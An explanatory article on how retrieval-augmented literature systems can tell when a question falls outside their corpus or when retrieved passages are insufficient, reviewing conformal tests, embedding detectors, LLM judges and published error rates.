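# How literature-based AI systems can recognise questions they cannot answer

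## How literature-based systems work and where their knowledge ends

A literature-based AI system answers a question by searching a collection of scientific papers for relevant passages, which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) then synthesises into an answer, normally with citations. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *From Papers to Mechanisms* (2026) describes PaperQA2 as a system that searches the literature, synthesises what it finds and looks for contradictions. OpenScholar searches passages on a large scale and writes cited answers that draw on many papers.

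Research on such tools is recent and leans towards biomedicine. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, found 34 peer-reviewed papers on using language models to find or screen literature, nine of them from 2024 and 24 from 2025. They distinguish real searching from a chatbot listing references from memory without querying any database. A literature-based system also contains a language model, so it can start answering from memory instead of searching, and the user may not notice.

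### From papers to an answer

Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research have built such a system for climate and Earth-system science. Kart Tokmak, Caesar and colleagues describe it in *A domain-adapted retrieval-augmented framework for transparent Earth system assessment* (2026) in enough detail to follow each step.

A literature-based system starts with a corpus, the papers it has indexed and can search. For their tests, the team gathered 12,834 documents dated 2024 from three scholarly databases. The corpus has the full text of 3,634 of them and only the abstracts of the other 9,200.

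Software then cuts every document into passages of at most 800 characters, about the length of a short paragraph. Neighbouring passages share up to 100 characters, which helps preserve an argument that straddles a cut. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

When a user types a question, the same model embeds the question. The retriever, the part of the system that selects passages, compares it with the stored embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. *MUST-RAG* (2025), which applies the method to questions about music, gives the standard formula for a question q and a passage p:

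sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(p)‖)

Here E is the function that turns a text into its embedding. The retriever ranks the passages by this score and returns the top k. The builder chooses k in advance, and the Potsdam team set it to four.

The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives those four passages along with the question and an instruction to stay with the evidence. It writes one word or word fragment at a time. The probability of each depends on the question, the passages, the text so far and the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anything the model absorbed in training can therefore influence the answer through the parameters, regardless of the instruction.

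Retrieval improves answers. The Potsdam team scored four generators on 50 questions from 0 to 1, mostly on agreement with the facts in an expert's reference answer. The generators averaged between 0.72 and 0.81 with retrieval and between 0.58 and 0.63 without it. But, as the team acknowledges, the experts wrote each question from a paragraph of a paper already in the corpus, so every question had an answer there. This is a sensible way to test ranking, but it cannot show what the system does when the answer is missing.

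### Why the design hides its limits

The ranking step always returns passages, even when none are relevant. If a user asks the climate corpus how to tune a lute, the retriever still returns the four nearest passages. A builder can add a minimum score so that the retriever returns nothing when every passage falls below it, but the basic design doesn't include one.

When a question is far off topic, like the lute question, the retrieved passages look absurd. A system is more likely to go wrong when its sources cover the subject but don't contain the answer. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) warned that such questions could lead a system to respond anyway. A passage can be close in meaning to a question without containing the answer (researchers call containing the answer "sufficient context"). *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) describes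 searches that correctly return the passages nearest to the question, all of which are on topic but don't help answer it. In tests on tables, *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) found that retrievers reliably reached the right group of sources but often did little better than chance at picking the one that held the answer.

Generators vary in how they handle near misses. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a system using embedding search answered four of five questions that had no answer in the document. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate, and a larger test suggests that the rate depends heavily on the product. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 web documents into three commercial systems and asked each system 18 factual questions, three times each, whose answers were not in the documents. CustomGPT.ai's system answered in 16.7%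 of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's Gemini in 98.1%. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though they released their logs and claim no real difference between their own product and OpenAI's. The gap between those two systems and Gemini is too wide for the small sample to explain.

Gemini gave 53 answers, of which 33 were correct. The documents cannot have supplied these answers, so the authors attribute them to "parametric leakage", their term for answers that come from the model's training instead of the retrieved text. A user who checked a few of these answers would find most of them right and have no reason to suspect that they didn't come from the documents.

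The Potsdam figures show that it is hard to judge whether an answer is correct from how it reads. For three of the four generators, removing the papers lowered the score for how directly the answer addressed the question by at most 0.04, while correctness fell by 0.09 to 0.19. The automatic judge also gave some answers zero for directness because they contained words such as "likely" or "uncertain", which often came straight from the source papers. Tuning a system to raise its directness score would therefore make its answers less cautious.

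Citations are weaker evidence than they seem that a system has answered a question. On one example chemistry question, *AskChem* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 working alone invented 6 of 14 article identifiers, whereas all 22 citations resolved when it used retrieved material. If a single question is any guide, retrieval reduces invented citations. But it also removes the most obvious warning sign, since a genuine paper that does not answer the question looks as credible in a reference list as one that does.

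### Four boundaries

"The system doesn't know" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different repair.

The boundary of the corpus is the easiest to picture. The corpus excludes papers that nobody indexed and the full text of papers included only as abstracts, which in the Potsdam case is most of them. Adding documents extends this boundary. Corpora differ in how much they leave out. For *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the developers pooled the results of seven retrievers on a set of queries from Kenya and found no relevant passage for 3.5% of the queries, or 10.6% under a stricter standard of relevance.

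Even when the corpus contains the answer, the retriever may not find it. The *MAM-AI* developers described the same patient in two ways, once with "severe nausea" and once with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical name for the condition. The corpus contained the right guidance, but the retriever found it with only one of the wordings, and the two answers differed greatly. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that when the retriever misses evidence in this way, the generator can make something up.

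Retrieving more documents for the same query can still miss many relevant ones. In *Re:CAP*, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 171,000 COVID-19 documents, using 50 queries with about 493 relevant documents each. A keyword search that returned 500 documents per query found 24% of the relevant ones. The team then had a language model list topics missing from the first answer and put new questions about them to the same retriever. Of the relevant documents found this way, 21.2% were absent from the combined top 500 results of three search methods.

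Part of the retriever's boundary may be mathematical. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how long an embedding must be if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query is to rank exactly that set on top, with a score gap of at least 2γ over the rest. They proved that the length d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

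where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The reasoning is geometric: each set needs its own query, the queries must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many points that far apart. For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the bound is 52 numbers when k is 10 and 3,296 when k is 1,000. Many large search engines use fewer than 1,000. No user needs every possible set, though, and for a system that returns four passages the bound is low.

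The experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss. The researchers wrote 50,000 short texts about what invented people like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct texts. Leading embedding models struggled to get 20% of the correct texts into their top 100. Keyword search came close to a perfect score, but in a smaller version of the test its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. The proof does not show which real questions will fail, so builders have to find out by testing.

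The generator's trained knowledge is also limited. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2024, defines three nested boundaries that separate four types of knowledge. The outward boundary encloses what a model gets right under every wording that testers try. The parametric boundary also includes knowledge that the model's parameters hold but only some wordings bring out. The universal boundary adds what humans know and the model does not. What nobody knows lies outside all three.

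This scheme describes a language model on its own, so it has no boundary for the corpus or retriever that a literature-based system adds. Its outermost boundary also does not quite match the limit of published knowledge, because people know a good deal that they never write up. Research gaps lie beyond that limit. They are questions that evidence could answer but that no published study has answered. A better search cannot close a research gap, because someone still has to do the study.

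Confusing these boundaries leads to treating whatever a collection does not record as false, which database theorists call the closed-world assumption. That assumption suits an airline's passenger list, where anyone not listed has no seat. The open-world assumption treats whatever is not recorded as unknown. It is the right one for a corpus of papers, which is a partial copy of a literature that is itself a partial record of the world. A system that turns "the search returned nothing on this" into "there is no evidence for this" makes the closed-world assumption without stating it. Even "this corpus contains nothing on this" goes too far if the retriever may have missed the passage.

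### Three limits and a running example

A literature-based system can reach three different limits, and its answer will look equally fluent to the user in each case. The indexed papers may not contain the answer, which makes the question out of corpus. The papers may offer an answer that rests on assumptions nobody has verified. Or no body of literature, however complete, could settle the question. Researchers have classified unanswerable requests more finely, but these three limits call for different checks.

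To distinguish them, suppose a hospital runs an assistant over a corpus of 20,000 papers on sleep, and its staff ask it five questions.

1. *What is the melting point of gallium?* This is a "far" out-of-corpus question, because the whole subject is foreign to the corpus. A good response says that the collection covers sleep research and has nothing on metals. It might still give the figure from the generator's training, provided it labels the figure as coming from there.

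2. *Does melatonin improve sleep after a kidney transplant?* The example stipulates that none of the 20,000 papers answers this, although many discuss melatonin and some discuss kidney patients. That makes it a "near" out-of-corpus question. A good response reports that the search found no study of transplant recipients, offers the neighbouring evidence as neighbouring evidence, and concludes neither that no such study exists nor that the drug is safe for these patients.

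3. *Why does phone light at bedtime cause insomnia?* The question contains a presupposition, something that every direct answer to it accepts as true: that phone light does cause insomnia. A good response brings this into the open and reports what the papers show about it before it offers any mechanism.

4. *How many hours should shift workers sleep to avoid heart disease?* Suppose the corpus has plenty of studies that relate hours of sleep to heart disease. To turn them into advice, one must assume that changing a person's sleep would change the risk, and not merely that people who sleep badly tend to be ill for other reasons. A good response gives the association, names the causal assumption and says how far anyone has tested it, in shift workers in particular.

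5. *Is it wrong to pay people to sleep less?* Papers can speak to what short sleep does to health or how people respond to such payments. They cannot settle whether the bargain is wrong. A good response separates the factual parts from the value judgement, answers the factual parts from the corpus and leaves the verdict to the person asking.

### What counts as declining

None of these good responses is a bare "I don't know", so "abstention", the usual word for declining, needs a careful definition. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressing uncertainty and partial abstention, where a response both declines and answers. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also count a response as abstention when it points out a problem in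 the user's question. In this broad sense, abstention means declining to give a direct answer, and the response to the phone-light question qualifies.

A system that can abstain can also make false refusals, which means declining questions it could have answered. Wen and colleagues measure false refusal as the share of answerable questions that a system declines. The answer rate, which many papers call "coverage", is the share of all questions that the system answers. It belongs with accuracy when answering, which is the share of those answers that are correct.

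Quoting only accuracy or only the answer rate can mislead badly. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, all three products were between 97.0% and 98.0% accurate when they answered, which makes them look interchangeable. But their answer rates were 88.9% for CustomGPT.ai, 96.7% for OpenAI and 99.8% for Gemini. The documents contained answers to 98.2% of the questions, so CustomGPT.ai's system must also have declined some questions it should have been able to answer. Most of its refusals came when its search returned no sources, but in 11% of them the search had returned some.

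## Testing whether a question falls outside the corpus

A system uses the least computation when it catches a question the corpus cannot answer before the generator writes anything. Some working systems already do this. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules, runs an assistant for scientists who submit structures to it. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes how a quick language-model call first classifies each message as on-topic or off-topic. Only questions about submissions, data formats or structural biology go on to the search, which excludes sales pitches, job applications and spam.

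A filter like this would stop the gallium question from the sleep example, but it would let through the one about melatonin after a kidney transplant because that question is about sleep. To catch questions like the second one, a check has to compare them with the papers themselves.

A language model's assessment of its own knowledge can't replace a test of the corpus. In one common design, the system searches only if the model first indicates that it can't answer unaided. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, warns that models assess the limits of their own knowledge poorly, and describes a more robust signal: whether the answer stays the same when the system rewords the question. But even a perfect signal of this kind would show only whether the model needs the corpus, not whether the corpus can help answer the question.

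### When a corpus helps with a question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, turn "can help" into a definition, which they call query-knowledge relevance. For a question q and a corpus D it is

r(q | D) = sup over θ { sup over P ⊆ D of Pr(correct | q, P) − Pr(correct | q) }

Here θ is a generator, P is any set of passages from the corpus, and "sup" means the largest value attainable. The first probability is the generator's chance of answering correctly with the passages, and the second is its chance without them. So r is the most that passages from the corpus could improve any generator's chance of answering correctly. Li and colleagues call a question "in-knowledge" if r is above zero and "out-of-knowledge" otherwise, and the second term means roughly the same as "out of corpus".

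The match is only rough because the definition counts any improvement, however small. A passage that raises a generator's chance of being right from 20% to 21% makes the question in-knowledge, though that passage would not normally be called sufficient context. The classification also depends on which generators one considers. If all of them already answer correctly from memory, the papers cannot improve their accuracy, and the question counts as out-of-knowledge even when the answer is in the corpus.

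Nobody can compute r in general because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, that would mean trying every set of passages and averaging over every possible answer. They instead measure whether a new question resembles questions that the corpus can definitely answer.

### The test, worked through

The builder first collects calibration questions and verifies that the corpus answers them. For each one, the retriever finds the nearest passages and turns their similarities to the question into a score. The simplest score is the similarity of the single nearest passage. The system scores each new user question the same way and compares the result with the calibration scores. If the new score is unusually low, the system flags the question as probably outside the corpus.

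Statisticians call this a goodness-of-fit test. It starts by assuming that the new question comes from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The p-value is the chance that a question from that distribution would look at least as unusual as the new one. The system flags any question whose p-value is at or below a level the builder chooses, often 5%. That level is supposed to be the false-alarm rate, the share of answerable questions that the test flags. If the system declines every question it flags, each false alarm is also a false refusal.

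Suppose the sleep assistant has 99 calibration questions, and a new question is less similar to the corpus than 97 of them. The formula that Li and colleagues use gives

p = 1 − (1 + 97) / (1 + 99) = 0.02

The standard formula comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that turn any score into a p-value by ranking it against held-out examples. In the version that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, one adds 1 to the number of calibration examples at least as unusual as the new one. Two of the 99 questions are less similar to the corpus than the new question, so

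p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03

The gap arises because the conformal formula counts the new question among the unusual ones, whereas Li and colleagues add the extra 1 to the count of ordinary ones. The conformal formula is correct. If the new question is answerable and no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3% chance of landing in the last three.

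At the 5% level, Li and colleagues' formula flags the last six places instead of the last five, so 6% of answerable questions trigger a false alarm. At the 1% level it flags two places instead of one, which doubles the intended rate. It also gives p = 0 to a question less similar than all 99 calibration questions, although 99 examples cannot rule anything out completely. With 300 calibration questions, the number they drew in their main experiments, the false-alarm rate is 5.3% with their formula and 5.0% with the corrected one. The error therefore hardly matters for their results, but it would matter to a builder with a few dozen questions.

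Small calibration sets are also a problem under the conformal formula. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives exact limits on the false-alarm rate. With 50 calibration questions at the 5% level, the rate lies between 3.9% and 5%. With fewer than 19, the smallest possible p-value is above 5%, so the test cannot flag any question.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues warn that the one set a builder has may give a higher false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration questions and a 5% level, the rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 questions, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues also construct a stricter p-value that stays valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, though it can miss more outliers.

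### When there are no calibration questions yet

A new system has no users, so it has no record of answerable questions. Li and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 passages from the corpus and had it write questions and answers. They included the answers to make sure that each passage answers its question.

On one of the paper's two corpora, a collection of abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed, synthetic questions gave almost the same cut-off as real ones. On the other, 18 English medical textbooks, they made the test too lenient. The paper's error rates imply that false alarms fell from 5% to between 1% and 3%, and the test caught 53% of one set of outside research questions instead of 76%. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since questions written from a single passage could sit unusually close to the corpus and make the test too strict. Synthetic questions are good enough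 to start with, but the false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed, and a builder can't predict whether it will be too high or too low.

Once the system has users, a second test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the scores of a whole batch of recent questions with those of the calibration questions. It measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the two sets of scores. With 50 questions in each set, a gap above 0.27 is significant at the 5% level.

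Li and colleagues found that the batch test was positive every time when everyday common-sense questions made up 30% of the batch put to the medical textbooks. This is because 15 questions out of 50 create a gap of 0.30 on their own if they score worse than every calibration question. When the outside questions came from medical exams, they had to make up at least 60% of the batch before the test was positive every time. The builder can learn from a positive result that users have started asking for something different, but not which questions are responsible or whether the corpus can answer them.

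### Far questions and near ones

To measure how well the single-question test works, Li and colleagues used questions labelled as inside or outside each corpus. They took the inside questions from a set built from that corpus: US medical licensing questions for the textbooks, and PubMedQA research questions for the abstracts. Questions from other sets counted as outside. Each run drew 300 inside and 300 outside questions.

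They report the results mainly as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen outside question gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen inside one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off, so the table also gives the share of outside questions that the test caught when it flagged 5% of the inside ones. (The paper's wording describes a different quantity, but its error rates fit only this one.) All the figures use the similarity of the nearest passage as the score.

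| Outside questions | AUROC, PubMed | Caught, PubMed | AUROC, textbooks | Caught, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.66 | 17% | 0.97 | 81% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | inside | inside | 0.96 | 76% |
| MMLU-Med (medical exams) | 0.74 | 48% | 0.85 | 50% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 0.83 | 48% | 0.95 | 69% |
| WikiQA (web searches) | 0.99 | 98% | above 0.99 | 99% |
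| TruthfulQA (general) | above 0.99 | above 99% | above 0.99 | above 99% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday) | above 0.99 | above 99% | above 0.99 | 100% |

The test is excellent at detecting questions far from the corpus but weak on those close to it, and it would look weaker still in practice. If one question in ten were outside the corpus, and all of these were as hard to spot as the BioASQ questions were on PubMed, the test would catch about 17 of the 100 outside questions in a set of 1,000. It would also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 inside the corpus, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

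### What the labels measure

A more serious problem with the near figures is that the questions may be mislabelled. The PubMed experiment counted every BioASQ question as outside the corpus because of the dataset it came from, and Li and colleagues don't report checking whether the abstracts contained an answer. Experts wrote the BioASQ questions to be answered from the biomedical literature, much of which is indexed in PubMed. If the abstracts did answer many of them, a perfect detector of missing answers would have let those questions through, and each one would have been scored as an error.

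The results suggest that the test may detect unfamiliar kinds of question, whether or not the corpus contains the answer. With PubMed, the inside questions were research questions, and the hardest outside set to detect was also made up of research questions. With the textbooks, the inside questions came from an exam, and the hardest outside set was also made up of exam questions. The test caught 17% of the BioASQ research questions with PubMed and 81% with the textbooks, though some of that difference may reflect what the two corpora contain.

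There is some evidence that the label was fair for one near set, the PubMedQA questions paired with textbooks. GPT-3.5 answered 48.6% of these questions correctly on its own but only 22.9% with passages from the textbooks. On everyday questions, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 29.0%. These drops are also a good reason to screen questions, since irrelevant passages mislead the generator. They don't prove that r was zero, because r is defined by the best passages and the best generator. The paper gives no comparable figures for BioASQ on PubMed.

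For the sleep assistant, the test should flag the gallium question but will probably pass the melatonin one, because the corpus covers its subject. It could also flag an answerable question if a nurse phrased it unlike any of the calibration questions. The system has to check the retrieved passages to find out whether they contain an answer.

### Good retrievers can be poor detectors

The embedding model that finds the best passages is not always the best at detecting when there are none. Li and colleagues compared six retrievers on the textbooks. MedCPT, which was trained on PubMed search logs, led to the most correct answers on the licensing exam but had the lowest AUROC of the six for detecting outside questions. It was also worse at detecting everyday questions than biomedical research questions, the reverse of what one would expect.

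Li and colleagues suspect that the specialised training is the cause. Plausibly, a model trained only on medical searches never learned how to represent questions about anything else, so it can place them close to medical passages by accident. A builder can avoid this problem by using one embedding model for retrieval and a general one for the check, but this requires embedding the corpus twice.

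### Learning from outside questions as well

The test by Li and colleagues needs examples only of answerable questions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2026) train their detector on questions both inside and outside the corpus. They first compress the embeddings, hoping that a few dimensions are enough to show whether a question falls within the corpus.

Their method starts from the embeddings of the documents, each 768 numbers long. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these embeddings vary most, and the researchers keep the top 200. From those they choose a smaller number, m, either by taking the directions with the most variation or by running a t-test on each to find the ones that best separate training questions inside the corpus from those outside it. Projecting a new question onto the chosen directions reduces it to m numbers,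 often fewer than 15.

The simplest decision rule gives a new question the majority label of the training questions inside a ball around it. If the ball is empty, the question counts as outside the corpus. Two variants replace the ball with a cube or a box with unequal sides. The researchers also tried three standard classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each class as a blend of bell-shaped clusters.

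On clean data, the ball rule and the support vector machine both reached 98.5% accuracy for a corpus of COVID-19 vaccine questions, and the support vector machine reached at least 93% on all four datasets. The outside questions came from other fields altogether, so this is again the far case. A plain nearest-neighbour rule on all 768 dimensions did about as well, which suggests that the compression reduces computation more than it improves accuracy.

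The harder test used real attacks. The vaccine questions came from the logs of a public chatbot that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had targeted with hostile messages. The researchers labelled 201 of these messages by hand as inside or outside the corpus. The training data for this test's detectors used vaccine questions as inside examples and machine-written attacks as outside ones. The three classifiers scored between 51% and 61%, and the best geometric rule scored 77.1%.

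Even 77.1% probably overstates how well the best rule works. Three different methods in the same comparison scored exactly 76.6%, or 154 out of 201, probably because 154 of the messages were outside the corpus and these methods rejected everything. If so, the best rule, with 155 right, got only one more message right than rejecting everything would. Other results in the paper point the same way. On a test made up only of 4chan messages from outside the corpus, one version of the ball rule scored 99.6%, but it found a neighbouring training question for only 0.4% of them. It had learned such a small region that almost anything new fell outside it.

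### Language models as judges

A builder could instead ask a language model whether the question fits the corpus, but this worked very poorly when Li and colleagues tried it. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how relevant the retrieved textbook passages were to each question. On biomedical research questions, the AUROC was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for GPT-4. A value below 0.5 means that the models usually rated the outside question as the more relevant one. Given the doubts about the labels, some of those ratings may have been right. The labels for the everyday questions are less doubtful, and on those both models scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. For a question about playing games with children, GPT-3.5 gave the highest rating to passages on domestic and youth violence and wrote that they discussed such games.

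Newer models do better. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues put 300 questions to GPT-4o, half of them reworded vaccine questions (inside the corpus) and half from 4chan (outside it). They also gave it lists of the inside questions and of machine-written attacks. GPT-4o classified 215 questions correctly, against 182 for the mixture model, the best of their own detectors. They call the two comparable, but the gap is 11 percentage points. GPT-4o's lead came from the outside questions, which matter most for this check. It caught 89 of the 150, while the mixture model caught 48. The mixture model wrongly rejected fewer inside questions, 16 against 24. The ball rule rejected 77 of the 150 inside questions, so rewording alone defeated it about half the time.

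Three things make these totals uncertain. The researchers chose both the best prompt and the best detector using the same 300 questions, so both scores are somewhat inflated. GPT-4o got between 185 and 216 right with other prompting methods, and an automatically optimised prompt did worse than the one the researchers wrote by hand. Some of the 4chan questions may also have been answerable. Human raters scored the relevance of the answers to these questions at 4.54 out of 5 when the mixture model had accepted the question and 4.04 when it had rejected it.

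The small detector is faster and cheaper than GPT-4o. It takes about 26 millionths of a second once the question has an embedding, while GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds and each call cost money. A builder could run the detector on every question and use the language model only for doubtful cases, though each extra check adds some false refusals. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably score higher on the same questions.

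### The builder's choices

The similarity of the nearest passage is a good default score. Li and colleagues tried seven scores, and on the textbooks six of them were nearly tied. On PubMed the nearest-passage score led on every near set, with 0.66 on BioASQ against 0.58 or 0.59 for the other six. One of those six, the "energy" score, adds up the exponentials of the top 32 similarities and takes the logarithm. When the similarities are close together, this is almost the same as averaging them, which explains why the energy and average scores agree to three decimal places in most of the tests.

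Entropy, which measures how evenly similarity is spread over the retrieved passages, is the score to avoid. It doesn't change if every similarity drops by the same amount, so it can't show that the whole corpus is far from the question. With PubMed as the corpus, entropy identified 9% of the TruthfulQA questions as outside it, while the other scores identified more than 99%.

The best calibration set consists of real questions, each of which someone has checked that the corpus answers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in the reference set make the standard test too conservative. An uncleaned log of user questions will contain some that the corpus can't answer, and including them makes the test accept more unanswerable questions. The set should also cover the different ways people ask, or the test will flag answerable questions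 that are phrased unusually.

Several hundred calibration questions would be safer than 100. Li and colleagues found the same AUROC with 100, 300 and 500 questions and concluded that 100 are enough. But AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the test questions, which the number of calibration questions doesn't affect. That number does affect the cut-off, so the spread of 2 percentage points at 99 questions is a better guide to how many are needed.

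Since the test is good only at catching far questions, it makes sense to set a lenient cut-off and use the test only for those. On the textbooks, the lenient synthetic cut-off reduced false alarms to between 1% and 3%, and the test still caught at least 97% of every far set. It missed more near questions, but it had never caught those reliably.

The builder has to recalibrate the test by rescoring the calibration questions whenever the embedding model or passage length changes, because either change affects every score. Adding papers also requires rescoring. A bigger corpus can only bring the nearest passage closer, so new questions score higher relative to the stored calibration scores, and the test gradually becomes more lenient. Rescoring takes little compute because it needs no generated answers. Removing papers is more work, since someone must verify that the corpus still answers the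 calibration questions. An alarm from the batch test is also a reason to check whether the corpus can answer the new questions. If it can, they belong in the calibration set. If it can't, the corpus may need more papers.

Many builders copy a similarity threshold from a tutorial or an earlier project instead of calibrating one. This fails because the range of similarity scores differs between embedding models. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) gives an example from code matching. With BGE-small, a cosine similarity of 0.71 already indicates a strong match. With E5-small, most unrelated pairs score near 0.85, and a match of the same quality needs about 0.92. A threshold of 0.8 would reject many good matches from BGE-small and accept nearly everything from E5-small.

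*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) proposes converting each model's similarity scores to a common scale by fitting an increasing function to sentence pairs that people have rated. Across six models, one threshold on this scale selected pairs of similar quality. Because the function preserves the order of scores, it can't make a model better at separating questions inside the corpus from those outside it. The scale also shifted when Tacheny applied it to sentences that other people had rated differently. For a check on a particular corpus, ranking a new question against calibration questions is a more direct way to make scores comparable across models, because being less similar to the corpus than 97 out of 99 answerable questions means the same thing whichever model produced the scores.

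## Judging whether the retrieved passages are enough

The kidney-transplant question will probably pass a topic check, so the system also has to judge whether the retrieved passages answer it. A passage's rank is a poor guide to this. For *FootprintRAG*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight researchers, who said that passages with matching terms may offer only background while lower-ranked ones contain the specific finding they need.

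### What makes a context sufficient

The definition of sufficient context comes from Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*. For a question Q and a context C, the set of passages that the generator receives, it is

C is sufficient for Q ⇔ there is some A′ that is a plausible answer to Q, given C

"Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. Joren and colleagues add that the context must contain everything needed for a definitive answer. Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

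The generator may combine facts from several passages, but it must not supply a missing link. A passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if other passages establish that his mother is Alice and that all her children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further passage in which Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille would show that the city is in France.

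Entailment, an older check, needs a candidate answer and tests whether the passages imply that it is correct. Sufficiency requires only that the passages support some answer. Passages that entail an answer are always sufficient, but sufficient passages may not entail the candidate answer. For example, if two people share a name, the passages may fully answer the question about one of them while the answer key refers to the other.

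This difference matters in practice because a working system has no answer key. The system could write an answer first and then check whether the passages entail it. But if that check failed, the builder wouldn't know whether the passages lacked the answer or the generator had drawn a wrong answer from them.

Suppose the sleep assistant retrieves three passages for the kidney-transplant question. One reports that melatonin helped adults with insomnia fall asleep sooner, another that transplant recipients sleep badly, and a third that melatonin helped patients on dialysis. Together they contain every term in the question, but the generator could answer only by assuming that transplant recipients respond as the people in the trials did, and no passage supports that assumption. The context is insufficient for the same reason as in Bob's case. A single trial that gave melatonin to transplant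 recipients and reported a clear effect on their sleep would make it sufficient, even if the trial was badly designed.

### Rating sufficiency automatically

Joren and colleagues had a language model apply the definition. Their best rater was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the question, the passages, instructions and one worked example. The instructions told it to list the smaller questions it would need to answer first, including any about assumptions in the original question, then to answer each one and judge whether the passages were enough. For the transplant question, the list might include whether any passage describes transplant recipients, whether they took melatonin and whether anyone measured their sleep. A system that stores this list has a record of what was missing from the passages.

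The rater agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 pairs of questions and contexts. Without the worked example, agreement fell to 87%. An entailment model scored 82.6%, even though it also received the correct answer. It was seldom wrong when it judged a context sufficient, but it missed 27% of the sufficient contexts. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the passages scored 80.9%.

The published rates imply that the rater accepted four of 53 insufficient contexts and rejected four of 62 sufficient ones. If the sleep assistant's rater did equally well, it would let through about eight in every 100 questions that the passages didn't answer, and stop about six in every 100 that they did answer. With only 115 pairs, the true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. The pairs also came from general-knowledge question sets, so the test is weak evidence of how well the rater would do on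 scientific questions, where the answer is often an effect that holds only under certain conditions.

A smaller model scored 87.8%. Its input was limited to 1,600 tokens (words or word fragments), so the researchers split the context into chunks and accepted it if any one chunk was sufficient. This method wrongly rejects contexts when the answer needs facts from two chunks, and each extra chunk adds another chance of wrongly accepting one. The paper's appendix prints this model's instructions with the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" swapped, so they need to be swapped back before reuse.

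### What generators do when the passages fall short

Joren and colleagues then tested how generators from 2024 behave with and without retrieval. Retrieval made them decline to answer less often. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that any context at all makes a model more confident.

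These falls look worse than they are. The 100% figure comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, and the other figures probably do too. A model without a search tool has good reason to decline such questions. The retrieved pages were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so a system that declined only the rest would abstain on 22.6%, not far from Gemini's 18.6%.

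The wrong answers are better evidence of a problem. For 52 of the human-labelled pairs, the context was insufficient. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 |

The models were right on 8% to 23% of these human-labelled questions. Joren and colleagues report that leading models did better on the larger public question sets, which the automatic rater labelled, where they were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. The human-labelled questions were chosen to depend on the context, so memory and guesswork helped less.

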